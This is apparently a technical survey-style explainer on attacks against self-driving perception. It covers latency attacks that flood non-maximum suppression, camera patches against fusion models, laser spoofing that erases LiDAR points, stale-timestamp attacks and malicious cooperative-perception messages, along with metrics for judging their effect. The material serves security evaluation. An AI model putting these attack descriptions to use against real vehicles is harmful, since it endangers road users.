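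A detector that processes each image separately should recover on the first clean frame if it has no backlog. The tracker takes longer because it must confirm lost objects again and may keep false ones until their tracks expire. A test must continue past the last attacked frame to record either effect.

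## When does a slower detector become a useless one?

Accuracy scores don't measure delay, so studies of latency attacks usually report how many times longer a step took under attack. A large ratio can be harmless. If a step normally takes a tenth of a millisecond, slowing it a hundredfold delays the object list by only about 10 milliseconds. Whether the list is still usable depends on the rest of the system.

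### The amplification factor and its baseline

In their latency survey, Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor, the ratio of attacked to normal cost, with a median in the denominator:

$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{M(x')}{\operatorname{median}\{\,M(b) : b \in B\,\}}$$

$M$ is the quantity measured (such as time, energy or the number of candidate boxes), $x'$ is the attacked input, and $B$ is a set of comparable normal inputs chosen in advance. If the attacker made the image by altering a clean one, the clean image's $M$ replaces the median.

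For a fair comparison, the attacked and clean runs need the same model, settings, hardware, traffic and number of jobs running at once. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) found in *COLA* that the delay in Baidu's Apollo driving software rose with the number of vehicles within 25 metres. Comparing an attack at a busy junction with clean footage of an empty road would therefore count delay caused by traffic as part of the attack's effect. Timing one attacked image a thousand times shows how much the computer's speed varies, but not how well the attack works on other images.

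The same delay under attack can give different slowdown factors, depending on the baseline. The survey describes DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers split between a small device and the cloud, which raised the delay to about 11 milliseconds on two datasets. The clean delay was 0.5 milliseconds on one and 7.4 on the other, so the factors were about 22 and 1.5. A factor should therefore be reported with the absolute times. If the baseline is zero, as with the number of detections on an empty road, the factor is undefined, and Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change.

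### From a slow stage to a late frame

Let a frame normally take time $T$ in total, and let the attacked stage account for a share $f$ of it. The stage takes $fT$ and everything else takes $(1-f)T$. If the attack makes the stage $A$ times slower and changes nothing else, the frame takes

$$(1-f)T + A f T = T\,[1 + f(A-1)].$$

The total slowdown is therefore $1 + f(A-1)$. The frame misses a deadline $D$, counted from its start, if this slowdown exceeds $D/T$, which means

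$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

Suppose $T$ is 30 milliseconds and $D$ is 100, which leaves 70 milliseconds to spare. A stage with a 5 per cent share normally takes 1.5 milliseconds and can grow to 71.5, nearly 48 times its normal length, before the frame is late. A stage with a 50 per cent share normally takes 15 milliseconds and can grow to 85, just under 6 times its normal length. The table gives the slowdown at which a 30-millisecond frame reaches each of three common deadlines.

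| Stage's normal share of the time | 33 ms deadline | 50 ms deadline | 100 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 14.3 | 47.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 4.3 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

The formula also explains why SlowTrack slowed tracking by an average factor of 453.8 but the whole pipeline by only 28.4. Tracking must normally have taken roughly 6 per cent of the pipeline's running time, though a share calculated from two averages is only approximate.

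Both formulas assume that the stages run one after another, which isn't entirely true of Apollo. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo has separate detectors for camera images and LiDAR scans, and that the step that merges their results waits for the LiDAR. If the LiDAR branch took 60 milliseconds and the camera branch 30, an attack could double the camera branch's time without delaying the merged results.

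The assumption that nothing else changes can also fail. In the *TrackShield* tests, tracking under attack took 3 milliseconds longer than normal with the full defence, but Gu and colleagues report that the whole pipeline slowed by 15 per cent, or about 6 milliseconds. The other 3 milliseconds must have come from outside the tracker, perhaps from non-maximum suppression (NMS).

### Counting late frames

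For a frame $i$ with deadline $d_i$ and finishing time $c_i$, slack is the time left over and tardiness is the time by which the frame is late:

$$S_i = d_i - c_i, \qquad \tau_i = \max(0,\; c_i - d_i).$$

The deadline-miss rate is the share of frames whose processing finishes after the deadline. Gu and colleagues recommend subtracting the clean miss rate (the rate without an attack) from the rate under attack, rather than dividing by it, because a well-designed system has a clean rate near zero.

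Suppose a camera records 20 frames per second, each frame must be processed within 50 milliseconds of capture, and the software processes every frame in order. A frame normally takes 30 milliseconds, but an attack makes frames 2 and 3 take 120 milliseconds each. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Frame | Captured | Finished | Deadline | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
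| 2 (attacked) | 50 | 170 | 100 | −70 |
| 3 (attacked) | 100 | 290 | 150 | −140 |
| 4 | 150 | 320 | 200 | −120 |
| 5 | 200 | 350 | 250 | −100 |
| 6 | 250 | 380 | 300 | −80 |
| 7 | 300 | 410 | 350 | −60 |
| 8 | 350 | 440 | 400 | −40 |
| 9 | 400 | 470 | 450 | −20 |
| 10 | 450 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Two slow frames cause eight missed deadlines in a row. When frame 3 finishes, three more frames are already waiting in a queue, called the backlog. Frame 4 is clean, but it has to wait for frame 3, and after that the software catches up by only 20 milliseconds per frame. Frames 4 to 9 are all clean but late, and frame 10 is the first to finish on time. At 20 frames per second, those six frames amount to a recovery time of 0.3 seconds.

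The age of the output is the time since the camera captured the image used to produce the newest finished list. It grows until the next list arrives. Just before frame 3 finishes, the newest list still describes frame 2, which the camera captured 240 milliseconds earlier. A car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 6 metres in that time.

Eight of the ten frames are late, although the mean time per frame is 48 milliseconds, less than the 50 allowed. Someone who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that the system keeps up.

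Software that skips to the newest frame would do much better here. Frame 2 would still be late and frame 3 would produce no output, but frame 4 would finish just in time. Skipping prevents a backlog but leaves gaps in the output. Pham and colleagues describe a system running at 10 frames per second that drops any frame taking more than 100 milliseconds. They altered LiDAR scans to produce more detections, to test performance and not to attack the system. The average detection time rose by at most 11.5 milliseconds, but this small rise increased the percentage of dropped frames by 9 per cent.

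### Why the slowest frames matter

Real driving software has slow frames even without an attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Apollo averaged 73.73 milliseconds, within a 100-millisecond deadline, but its worst frame took 203.16 milliseconds, about twice the deadline. They also cite reports from commercial vehicles travelling at 5.6 metres per second, which can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away with the average delay of 164 milliseconds but need 8.3 metres when the delay is 740 milliseconds.

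For this reason, Lin, Zhang and colleagues argued in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018) for reporting high percentiles of the delay. One frame in 100 takes longer than the 99th percentile, or about one every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. One in 10,000 takes longer than the 99.99th percentile, or about one every five and a half minutes.

Like recall, however, percentiles don't show whether ten slow frames in a thousand were spread out or consecutive. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) similarly concluded from a field study of self-driving fleets that average, tail and maximum latency, and counts of timeouts, do not fully capture what safety requires.

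### Scoring a late list against the present

A deadline treats a list that is 1 millisecond late as a failure and one that is 1 millisecond early as a success. Streaming accuracy, which Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced, avoids this cut-off by comparing the newest available list with the world as it is now. Let $s_j$ be the time at which the detector produced its $j$-th output $\hat{y}_j$. At time $t$, the newest output is number

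$$\varphi(t) = \arg\max_j \{\, s_j : s_j < t \,\}$$

and the score compares $\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}$ with the true objects $y_i$ at the time $t_i$ of every frame. If no new output has arrived, the old one counts again.

Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame. A perfect box that is three frames old overlaps the car's current box with an intersection over union (IoU) of 70/130, or 0.54, and still counts as a match at the usual threshold of 0.5. When the box is four frames old, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, so the car counts as missed and the old box counts as a false alarm. For a parked car seen from a stationary vehicle, the delay would not lower the IoU.

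Li and colleagues tested detectors on street video at 30 frames per second. Their most accurate detector had an average precision (AP) of 38.0 when it could finish each frame before the next arrived, but 6.2 in real time, because it took about 700 milliseconds to process each frame.

| Detector | Time per frame | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 700.5 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast, with heavily shrunken images | 31.2 ms | 6.0 |
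| Intermediate | 56.7 ms | 12.0 |
| Intermediate, with better scheduling | 56.7 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 56.7 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with larger images | 92.7 ms | 17.8 |

The better schedule sometimes leaves the detector idle, because waiting a few milliseconds for a fresh frame can be better than starting on one about to become outdated. Forecasting moves the boxes to the objects' predicted current positions. The only detector in the table that meets a 33-millisecond deadline has the lowest score, and the best combination takes nearly three times as long. Meeting the frame interval is therefore a poor test of whether an output is useful.

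Later work has extended the measure. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) confirmed that it also applies to tracking and found that the score depends strongly on the surroundings. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to detectors that estimate 3D positions from camera images. Its benchmark includes random delays and queries the detector at several moments between outputs.

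To improve streaming accuracy, StreamYOLO, from *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), compensates for a one-frame delay by predicting where objects will be in the next frame. *DaDe* (2022) warns that this approach can fail when processing takes longer than the frame interval, because the prediction still reaches only one frame ahead. A latency attack would cause that longer delay, so StreamYOLO may be vulnerable to one.

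Streaming accuracy also combines two kinds of failure in one number, so a low score can mean that the detections were late, wrong or both. A version based on AP is also just as insensitive to low-confidence phantoms as AP itself. Scoring the attacked outputs twice, once against the frames they were computed from and once against the current scene, would separate the effects of delay and wrong content. The first score measures the damage to the content, and the gap between the two measures the damage from delay.

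### Six conditions for a system failure

In their survey, Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slow component causes the whole system to fail. The first is the component's share of the total time ($f$ in the formulas), which an attacker may be able to choose. In a system made of several models, an attack called AESOP increased computation 2,407-fold by targeting the route through the system that required the most computation, compared with 117-fold for an attack on the most vulnerable single model.

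The second is headroom, meaning whether the attack can slow the detector as much as the formula requires. YOLOv8 can pass at most 8,400 candidates to NMS at the usual image size. If the computer can process all of them before the deadline, an attack cannot make NMS late by adding candidates. EVADE's finding about graphics processors rests on this argument.

The third condition is the system's existing limits, because a timeout discards a detection list that arrives late. With defences against AESOP that grouped inputs, limited the queue or filtered by confidence, the system had to either let its output collapse or discard 96.7 per cent of its data. Under the working criterion, a frame is unusable whether its list is late or missing.

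The fourth is accumulation, where queues and trackers carry the effect of one frame into the next, so a short attack can cause a long outage, as in the table of ten frames. Accumulation shows up in backlog, consecutive misses and recovery time, but not in the slowdown of a single frame.

Shared resources are the fifth. GateDrain, an attack on a cloud service that many devices share, raised demand only 2.16-fold. But the service was already near capacity, so requests queued, and the 99th percentile of the delay for other users rose 2.26- to 12.8-fold. A car's computer may have little capacity to spare either. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) gives a preliminary estimate that accurate perception on 12 cameras could need more computing power than a modern automotive chip can deliver. A flood in the front camera could then delay processing of the side cameras' images too.

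Finally, whether a slower detector becomes useless depends on what the vehicle does with a late result. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a driving system with perception delayed by 0.1 seconds and running at reduced rates. At 5 perception updates per second, the driving score collapsed when the system held its last command until the next result, but hardly changed when a fast control loop kept correcting the commands in between.

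Only the first two conditions have a formula. The other four are things for a tester to examine, but they have no set limit, so the tester has to test the complete system to determine the outcome.

### Where the deadlines come from

The 33-millisecond deadline is the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. In their paper on the Underload defence, Wang and colleagues also give a deadline of 16.6 milliseconds for demanding tasks at 60 frames per second. Doubling the frame rate thus halves the deadline, although the road is no more dangerous.

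The 50-millisecond figure has at least two origins. *Beyond Planning* takes it from a control loop that runs 20 times per second. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues chose it because their pipeline couldn't meet the shorter deadline even without an attack, but that reason doesn't show that 50 milliseconds is safe. The Groundswell study links its 30-millisecond limit to the two highest levels of driving automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. According to the latency survey, however, these levels don't set a universal deadline for perception.

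The 100-millisecond limit comes partly from human reaction times. Lin and colleagues note that the fastest possible human action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, and conclude that a car should react within 100 milliseconds to be safer than a person. They give 600 milliseconds as the reaction time of a driver who expects an interruption and 850 for one who doesn't, so the limit is much stricter than ordinary human performance. They apply it to the whole process from recognising the scene to deciding what to do, so a detector that takes 90 milliseconds leaves only 10 for everything else. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still calls 100 milliseconds a widely adopted practical limit for urban driving.

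Tests of specific situations give a wide range of limits. Liu and colleagues delayed the driving commands by increasing amounts until the car crashed.

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 621.8 ms |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411.2 ms |
| Another car cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 235.5 ms |
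| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 159.5 ms |

These limits apply to the delay of the complete system, and only at city speeds. They don't include the wait for the next camera frame, which can last up to 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second if a hazard appears just after the previous frame.

Zhuyi, a method by Hsiao and colleagues, recalculates the limit as the car drives. For each nearby road user, it uses speeds, distances and predicted paths to find the longest delay that still lets the car brake in time. The shortest of these delays sets the frame rate each camera needs. In their test scenarios, the car stayed safe while processing 36 per cent or less of the frames it would process at a fixed rate of 30 per second.

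Zhuyi's model also shows how a modest delay can grow. A perception system often needs several frames to confirm a new object, so the model sets the reaction time to

$$t_r = l + K(l - l_0)$$

where $l$ is the delay per frame, $l_0$ is the current delay, and $K$ is the number of frames needed for confirmation. Hsiao and colleagues used $K = 5$. If an attack raised the delay from 33 to 100 milliseconds, the reaction time would rise from 33 to 435 milliseconds. Every frame would still meet a 100-millisecond deadline, but the car would react 0.4 seconds later.

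### What an attack paper should report

Gu and colleagues' survey recommends reporting the attacker's access and effort, the cost of the attack, the normal baseline, the effect on the system, and any defences that were running. For a car's detector, this means giving at least:

- what the attacker knows and can change, how long the preparation takes, and how many attempts fail
- the number of items entering the slow stage and its running time, together with the hardware, image size, confidence threshold and version of NMS
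- the normal time $T$, the stage's share $f$, the deadline $D$ with a reason for choosing it, and the largest number of items the model can produce
- the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of the delay, the miss rates on clean and attacked footage, the greatest tardiness, the longest run of misses, the age of the output, the backlog and the recovery time
- which caps and timeouts were active, what the vehicle does with a late result, and what happened to it in the test

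Box counts are easier to reproduce than processing times, which change with the hardware, and EVADE prefers them for that reason. For NMS, the count should cover the candidate boxes that enter it, not the boxes left afterwards.

A paper can also report timing in a way that lets readers apply their own deadline. *TrackShield* plots the full distribution of frame times, from which a reader can find the miss rate for any deadline. A published log of when each frame arrived and finished would be even more useful, because it would also show the runs of misses, the backlog and the time to recovery.

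## Can other sensors stand in for a disabled camera detector?

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR and radar, which work so differently from a camera that a pattern designed to fool the camera shouldn't directly affect them. LiDAR measures distance precisely by day and night, and produces a "point cloud", a set of 3D positions where its laser pulses hit something. It doesn't record colour, so it can find a lorry but can't read a traffic light. Radar measures speed well and works in fog and rain, but at a lower resolution. Sensor fusion combines camera, LiDAR and radar data and, according to Guesmi and Shafique, assumes that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions.

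### Merging two finished lists

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges their lists of detected objects. Khan and colleagues describe a typical method. It projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and matches it to a camera box if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds a threshold. The software also needs a rule for objects that appear on only one list.

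Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors each find 90 per cent of the relevant objects and miss objects independently. If the software accepts any object that either sensor reports, it misses only the 1 per cent that both miss (0.1 × 0.1). If it accepts only objects that both report, it finds 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9).

| Camera detector | Recall, either sensor | False obstacles, either sensor | Recall, both sensors | False obstacles, both sensors |
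|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.81 | At most 0.1 |
| Misses everything | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports 20 phantoms in the path | 0.99 | 20.1 | 0.81 | At most 0.1 |

The working criterion's example limits were a recall of at least 0.8 and at most one false obstacle. The "either" rule meets them when the camera misses everything but fails under the flood, while the "both" rule does the opposite. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore choose the attack that defeats it, whether the target is the camera or the LiDAR. The independence assumption is optimistic, since distant and half-hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

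A third sensor reduces the conflict. If radar were as good as the other two sensors and the software accepted any object that at least two of the three detected, recall would be 0.97 normally and 0.81 with the camera blinded, and a flood of false detections from one sensor would have little effect. But if radar found only 60 per cent of the objects, recall with the camera blinded would drop to 0.54.

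When the camera list is late, the software can continue without it, which has the same effect as an empty list. It can wait, which makes the merged list late too. Or it can reuse the previous camera list, but then the boxes of moving objects may no longer match those from the other sensors. If they don't match, the "both" rule drops those objects and the "either" rule counts them twice.

### Merging inside the network

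Early fusion combines the sensor data before producing any finished boxes. In most current models, one neural network extracts features from each sensor's data, merges them, and produces a single list of boxes. If the camera features wrongly indicate an empty or crowded road, no explicit rule determines the result. It depends on how much weight the network learned to give each sensor, so engineers have to find it by testing.

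A slow camera branch would delay the whole list of detections, because the later layers need both inputs. However, non-maximum suppression (NMS) runs after the camera and LiDAR features are merged, so phantom objects from the camera can slow it only if they remain after the merge.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, found that changes to the camera image alone could make objects disappear from a fusion model's output or create false ones, although its LiDAR was working. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, extended this to six newer camera-LiDAR models. They first measured which parts of the image each model was sensitive to, by optimising a perturbation $p$ together with a mask $M$ that controls how strongly $p$ applies at each point:

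$$\min_{p,\,M}\; \mathrm{MSE}(\text{detection scores},\, 0) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(M,\, 0)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term rewards low detection scores, and the second penalises a strong mask. The mask therefore stays strong only where changing the image helps suppress detections. Cheng and colleagues call a model "object-sensitive" if the mask is on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and "globally sensitive" otherwise.

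Two of the six models were globally sensitive. A patch on the road or a wall reduced their mean average precision (mAP) from 0.824 to 0.353, even though the LiDAR data were unchanged. The other four, which were object-sensitive, resisted such patches. In one example, a patch on the road made one model miss the objects near the patch but had no effect on another model. A patch attached to an object worked on every model, lowering that object's score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. Fusion therefore substantially protected four of the six models from a scene-wide attack, but protected them much less from an attack on one chosen object.

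### Attacks on the LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor usually keeps the strongest echo from each direction, and the software discards echoes that seem to come from very close to the sensor. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used laser light to create strong false echoes that appear to come from within that short range. The sensor records them instead of the real echoes, and the software then deletes them, leaving a gap in the point cloud.

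Indoors, with the sensor standing still, the gap was up to 45 degrees wide. At 20 metres, a gap that wide would be about 15 metres across, enough to cover most roads. In a test with a moving car, the attack had a 92.7 per cent success rate at removing at least 90 per cent of a traffic cone's points, and an 83.6 per cent success rate at removing all of them. But the car started 5 metres from the cone and drove at only about 5 km/h. The attack also weakened in daylight and with distance, which the researchers tested up to 10 metres.

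Cao and colleagues simulated the removal on recorded street scenes and tested whether the camera could compensate in three fusion models. They used 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that a LiDAR detector normally finds with high confidence. The table shows the percentage that each model detected.

| Fusion model | Pedestrians, normal | Pedestrians, points removed | Vehicles, normal | Vehicles, points removed |
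|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73 | 4 | 72 | 6 |
| AVOD | 80 | 3 | 82 | 8 |
| Autoware's late fusion | 63 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses a version of the "both" rule in which the LiDAR and camera boxes must overlap by at least 50 per cent. If there is no LiDAR box to match, it reports no object. Its detection rates were also the lowest without an attack. This is expected from the rule, though its detectors may also be weaker.

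The other two models lost at least 90 per cent of the objects they normally found. In these results, a detection counts only if its 3D box is accurate, which is hard to achieve from an image alone. When Cao and colleagues averaged over looser and stricter matching thresholds, Frustum-ConvNet still found 29 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 78 per cent normally, so the camera could still help to locate some vehicles roughly.

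An attacker can also slow a LiDAR detector, since it too uses NMS. In *SlowLiDAR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues moved points in recorded point clouds, or added up to 3 per cent more, to produce many false candidates. In tests of six detectors on a fast desktop graphics card, moving points increased the total processing time by about 3 to 4 times its normal value for three of them, and by 85, 137 and 327 times for the others. Much of this difference arose because NMS was generally more vulnerable when written in Python than in C++, a faster language.

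The slowdown also depends on the hardware. For the detector PIXOR, the total time increased 85-fold on the graphics card but only about 5-fold on an ordinary processor, although NMS itself slowed more on the processor (168-fold, compared with 116-fold). By the formula in the previous section, NMS normally takes about 73 per cent of the total time on the graphics card but only 3 per cent on the processor, where the neural network takes most of it.

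Liu and colleagues report ratios rather than milliseconds, so their results don't show which detectors would miss a deadline. The attack also assumes full knowledge of the detector and direct access to the digital point cloud. It transferred poorly between detectors: point clouds altered to attack PIXOR increased the number of candidates in PointPillars by only 1.3 times, compared with 166 times for those made to attack PointPillars. The researchers leave open whether physical signals could produce these changes.

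### Old data from one sensor

Fusion also requires the sensors' data to come from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, presents DejaVu, an attack that violates this requirement. An attacker with access to the car's internal network puts a current timestamp on old data from one sensor, so the software combines it with fresh data from the other. The merged list of objects may then include a pedestrian who has already left or omit one who has just appeared.

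They tested two fusion models, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table shows the mAP for cars, in per cent.

| Stream delayed by one frame | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | 9.7 | 9.6 |

An old camera image barely changed the models' scores, but old LiDAR data ruined them. Part of this fall may be due to strict scoring, since even a perfect box counts as wrong once it is old enough, as in the streaming example. A common IoU threshold for cars is 0.7, and a box 4 metres long falls below it when it is off by about 0.7 metres lengthwise. KITTI's LiDAR runs at about 10 frames per second, so a car moving at just over 7 metres per second relative to the sensor would cover that distance in one frame. The planner would still receive a detection of the car, but with an outdated position.

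BEVFusion's score also stayed at about 30 when the LiDAR delay grew from one frame to five. This is surprising because a longer delay should leave the boxes further from the real objects. Shahriar and colleagues don't explain the result.

A tracker that used both sensors had the opposite weakness. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the tracker's multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) from 82.1 to 22.1 per cent, while the same LiDAR delay hardly changed it. A car with a delayed camera could therefore detect objects well but still lose track of them.

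In a simulator running Autoware, old LiDAR data caused a collision with an oncoming truck that the system had missed. In another scene, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues haven't tested DejaVu on a physical vehicle, and the attacker would need access to the car's network and detailed knowledge of it. But an ordinary fault that delayed one sensor could cause similar errors.

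### Data from other vehicles

When a car's disabled camera detector misses a pedestrian, another car may have a clear view of them. In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio, either as raw data, neural network features, or finished detections. The leading systems send features, because raw data take up too much bandwidth and merging finished detections is less accurate.

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that one malicious participant can use this exchange to slow the other vehicles. The attacker alters the features in its messages so that the receiving car's network produces many false candidates, which overload NMS. The victim's own sensors work normally throughout. The table shows the average time per frame for four cooperative systems on an older graphics card, the RTX 2080 Super, and a much faster one, the RTX 4090.

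| System | RTX 2080 Super, normal | RTX 2080 Super, attacked | RTX 4090, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 1.29 s |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 1.73 s |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 0.48 s |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 1.04 s |

The study's headline figures are a slowdown of more than 90 times and a processing time of over 3 seconds per frame. In these averages, only CoAlign on the older card reaches both, but every attacked system far exceeds a 100-millisecond deadline. The older card was part of a real test vehicle, but the researchers fed it recorded data from simulated traffic and did not send messages by radio. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the victim's system.

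The delays are long for so few candidates. By default, the software passes at most 1,000 candidates to NMS, while in the Groundswell tests a camera detector with about 19,000 finished in 41 milliseconds. The cooperative systems' code must therefore take far longer per comparison, and a faster version of NMS would probably remove much of the delay. Lowering the cap shortened the delays but still left slowdowns of up to 20 times.

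ROBOSAC, a defence against false data, looks for malicious participants by running the perception system repeatedly. It restored AttFusion's mAP from 0 to 0.71, but the added processing time on the RTX 4090 rose from 81 to 778 times the normal value, or about 14 seconds per frame.

Wang and colleagues point out that jamming the radio would do less harm than CP-Freezer, because the victim would go back to using its own sensors and lose only the extra range. A car could presumably limit the damage from CP-Freezer in the same way if it also ran its own detector separately and ignored shared data when the merged result was late.

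### How much protection fusion gives

Researchers often recommend sensor fusion after demonstrating an attack on a single sensor. Khan and colleagues count 16 papers out of 48 with defences designed for several sensors, and find that such papers often give no evidence that the proposed fusion would stop the attack. Only seven of the 48 attack a fusion system, which Khan and colleagues attribute partly to the cost and difficulty of attacking several sensors at once and partly to a belief that redundancy is secure in itself.

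Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack on an early-fusion system. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data, which produced a high-confidence false detection. The "both" rule wouldn't stop this attack, because the two sensors agree. But they edited the sensor data directly, so the simulation doesn't show that an attacker could create both signals on a road.

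Fusion may still help despite the lack of tests. Work by Cheng and colleagues and by Shahriar and colleagues suggests that a working LiDAR can often keep obstacle detection going when the camera input is bad. The protection depends on the model, though, and the removal attack shows that a working camera is a much poorer substitute for LiDAR. Fusion also makes attacks harder, because the attacker needs to know how the car combines its sensors or disturb more than one. The car can also treat disagreement between sensors as a sign that something is wrong.

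A camera-only car lacks this protection. It has to estimate distance from images, which Guesmi and Shafique describe as an inherent weakness of cameras, so one attack can disrupt both the detection of an object and its estimated distance. Having several cameras helps if the attacker covers one lens or if a patch is visible to only one of them. But cameras that face the same way are exposed to the same roadside poster and the same low sun, and may feed the same neural network, so their failures are not independent. If a poster disabled two such cameras, the "either" rule would give a recall of 0, compared with 0.90 with a working LiDAR in the earlier example.

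## Does disabling the detector make the car crash or stop?

A camera detector can fail completely without the car doing anything wrong. If the road is empty, the car is right to keep driving, and if the LiDAR still detects a pedestrian ahead or the tracker is still tracking one, the car still brakes. A single phantom, a detection of an object that isn't there, can also stop a car whose detector otherwise works well.

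Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) distinguish model-level from system-level attacks in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. A model-level attack makes a neural network fail, for example by misclassifying an object or running slowly. A system-level attack changes the car's surroundings so that the car breaks a functional or safety requirement. They read 50 papers in full and kept 21 for their taxonomy. Some of the excluded studies tested an attack only on a dataset, and some tested one on a running vehicle without reporting how the vehicle behaved.

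### What an error needs to reach the brakes

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks and defences. For each kind of attack, it includes a graph of the errors the attack causes and the conditions under which one error leads to the next. Four of these conditions matter most for a disabled detector.

The error has to survive sensor fusion. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review were tested against a system with fusion.

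The attack also has to keep working across frames. The review rates an attack as only moderately continuous if it succeeds on fewer than 90 per cent of frames. Because the tracker retains objects from earlier frames, such an attack can sustain a false object but may not hide a real one.

Hard braking or a collision also requires an error close to the car's path. Nearby objects are the hardest to hide or invent because they fill more of the image and return more LiDAR points. An attacker can sometimes get around this by inventing a more distant object that moves towards the car's lane, since the software may predict that it will cross the car's path and brake early.

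Finally, some errors cause harm only in certain situations. A late object list causes a collision only if the vehicles' relative speeds leave too little time to react, and a missed sign matters only if the car had to obey it.

An attack that empties the whole list of detections doesn't need to pick out the dangerous object, so it meets the closeness condition whenever something is in front of the car. Making the attack last long enough is harder, as the size and distance limits on patches showed.

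These graphs record expert judgement and give no probabilities. Two people built each graph separately and then reconciled their versions, and 15 outside researchers mostly agreed with the results. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* also warns against testing on a simplified chain of research models. Apollo, for instance, smooths each object's track before forecasting and may not forecast slow objects, which blocks some attacks that work on simpler systems.

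### Recorded drives and closed loops

Most tests of a detector replay a recorded drive, so attacking the detector can't change how the car brakes or steers. In a closed-loop evaluation, usually run in a simulator, the attacked detector's output affects how the vehicle drives and therefore what the camera records next.

*RiskStage* (2026), a study of dangerous test scenarios, uses both methods. Its open-loop test checks a driving model's planned path for the next three seconds, testing at every tenth of a second whether the car would overlap another road user. In its closed-loop test, the model drives through simulated reconstructions of ten recorded scenes. The open-loop test can detect a bad plan but can't show whether the car would have corrected it half a second later.

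An attack can do more or less harm to a moving car than tests on a recording suggest. A car that misses a stop sign at 30 metres keeps approaching, so the sign grows in the image and the detector may find it in time for the car to brake. But a small steering error can put the car at an angle it would never have reached in the recording, and the next error is then larger.

Closed-loop runs vary even without an attack, so *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation that occurs in an unattacked run. It counts an attack as successful only if the average excess stays above a limit over a window of consecutive steps, so a single noisy moment isn't enough.

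Large errors in a recorded test are hard to translate into driving behaviour. Chen and colleagues altered the image of the car ahead in recorded videos and fed them to the neural network of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. When the other car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres in the estimated distance. An error that large must mostly be an overestimate, since the true distance was 20 metres at most. A car relying on that estimate might well drive too close, but the experiment didn't measure what the car would do.

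*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack on LiDAR data that vehicles share, first on recorded drives and then in the CARLA simulator with a car that perceived, planned and acted in every frame. The attack shifts the reported position of another vehicle. Shifting it into the car's lane made the car brake on a clear road. Shifting a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, the car was still moving at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from impact.

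### Measuring what the vehicle does

Danger-weighted accuracy scores estimate risk from the detector's errors, while vehicle-level measures record behaviour.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of runs in which the car hits something | Ignores near misses |
| Stop-line violation rate | Share of runs in which the car crosses a line where it should have stopped | Doesn't show whether anyone was in danger |
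| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value during a run of the gap divided by the closing speed | Depends on the scene as much as on the attack |
| Needless hard braking | Number of times the car brakes harder than a set limit with nothing in its path | Changes with the chosen limit |
| Time spent stopped | Seconds at a standstill with no reason to wait | Requires a judgement about which stops are justified |
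| Route completion | Share of the route covered before the run ends | Can stay at 100 per cent despite a collision |

If a car closes a gap of 12 metres at 8 metres per second, for example, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

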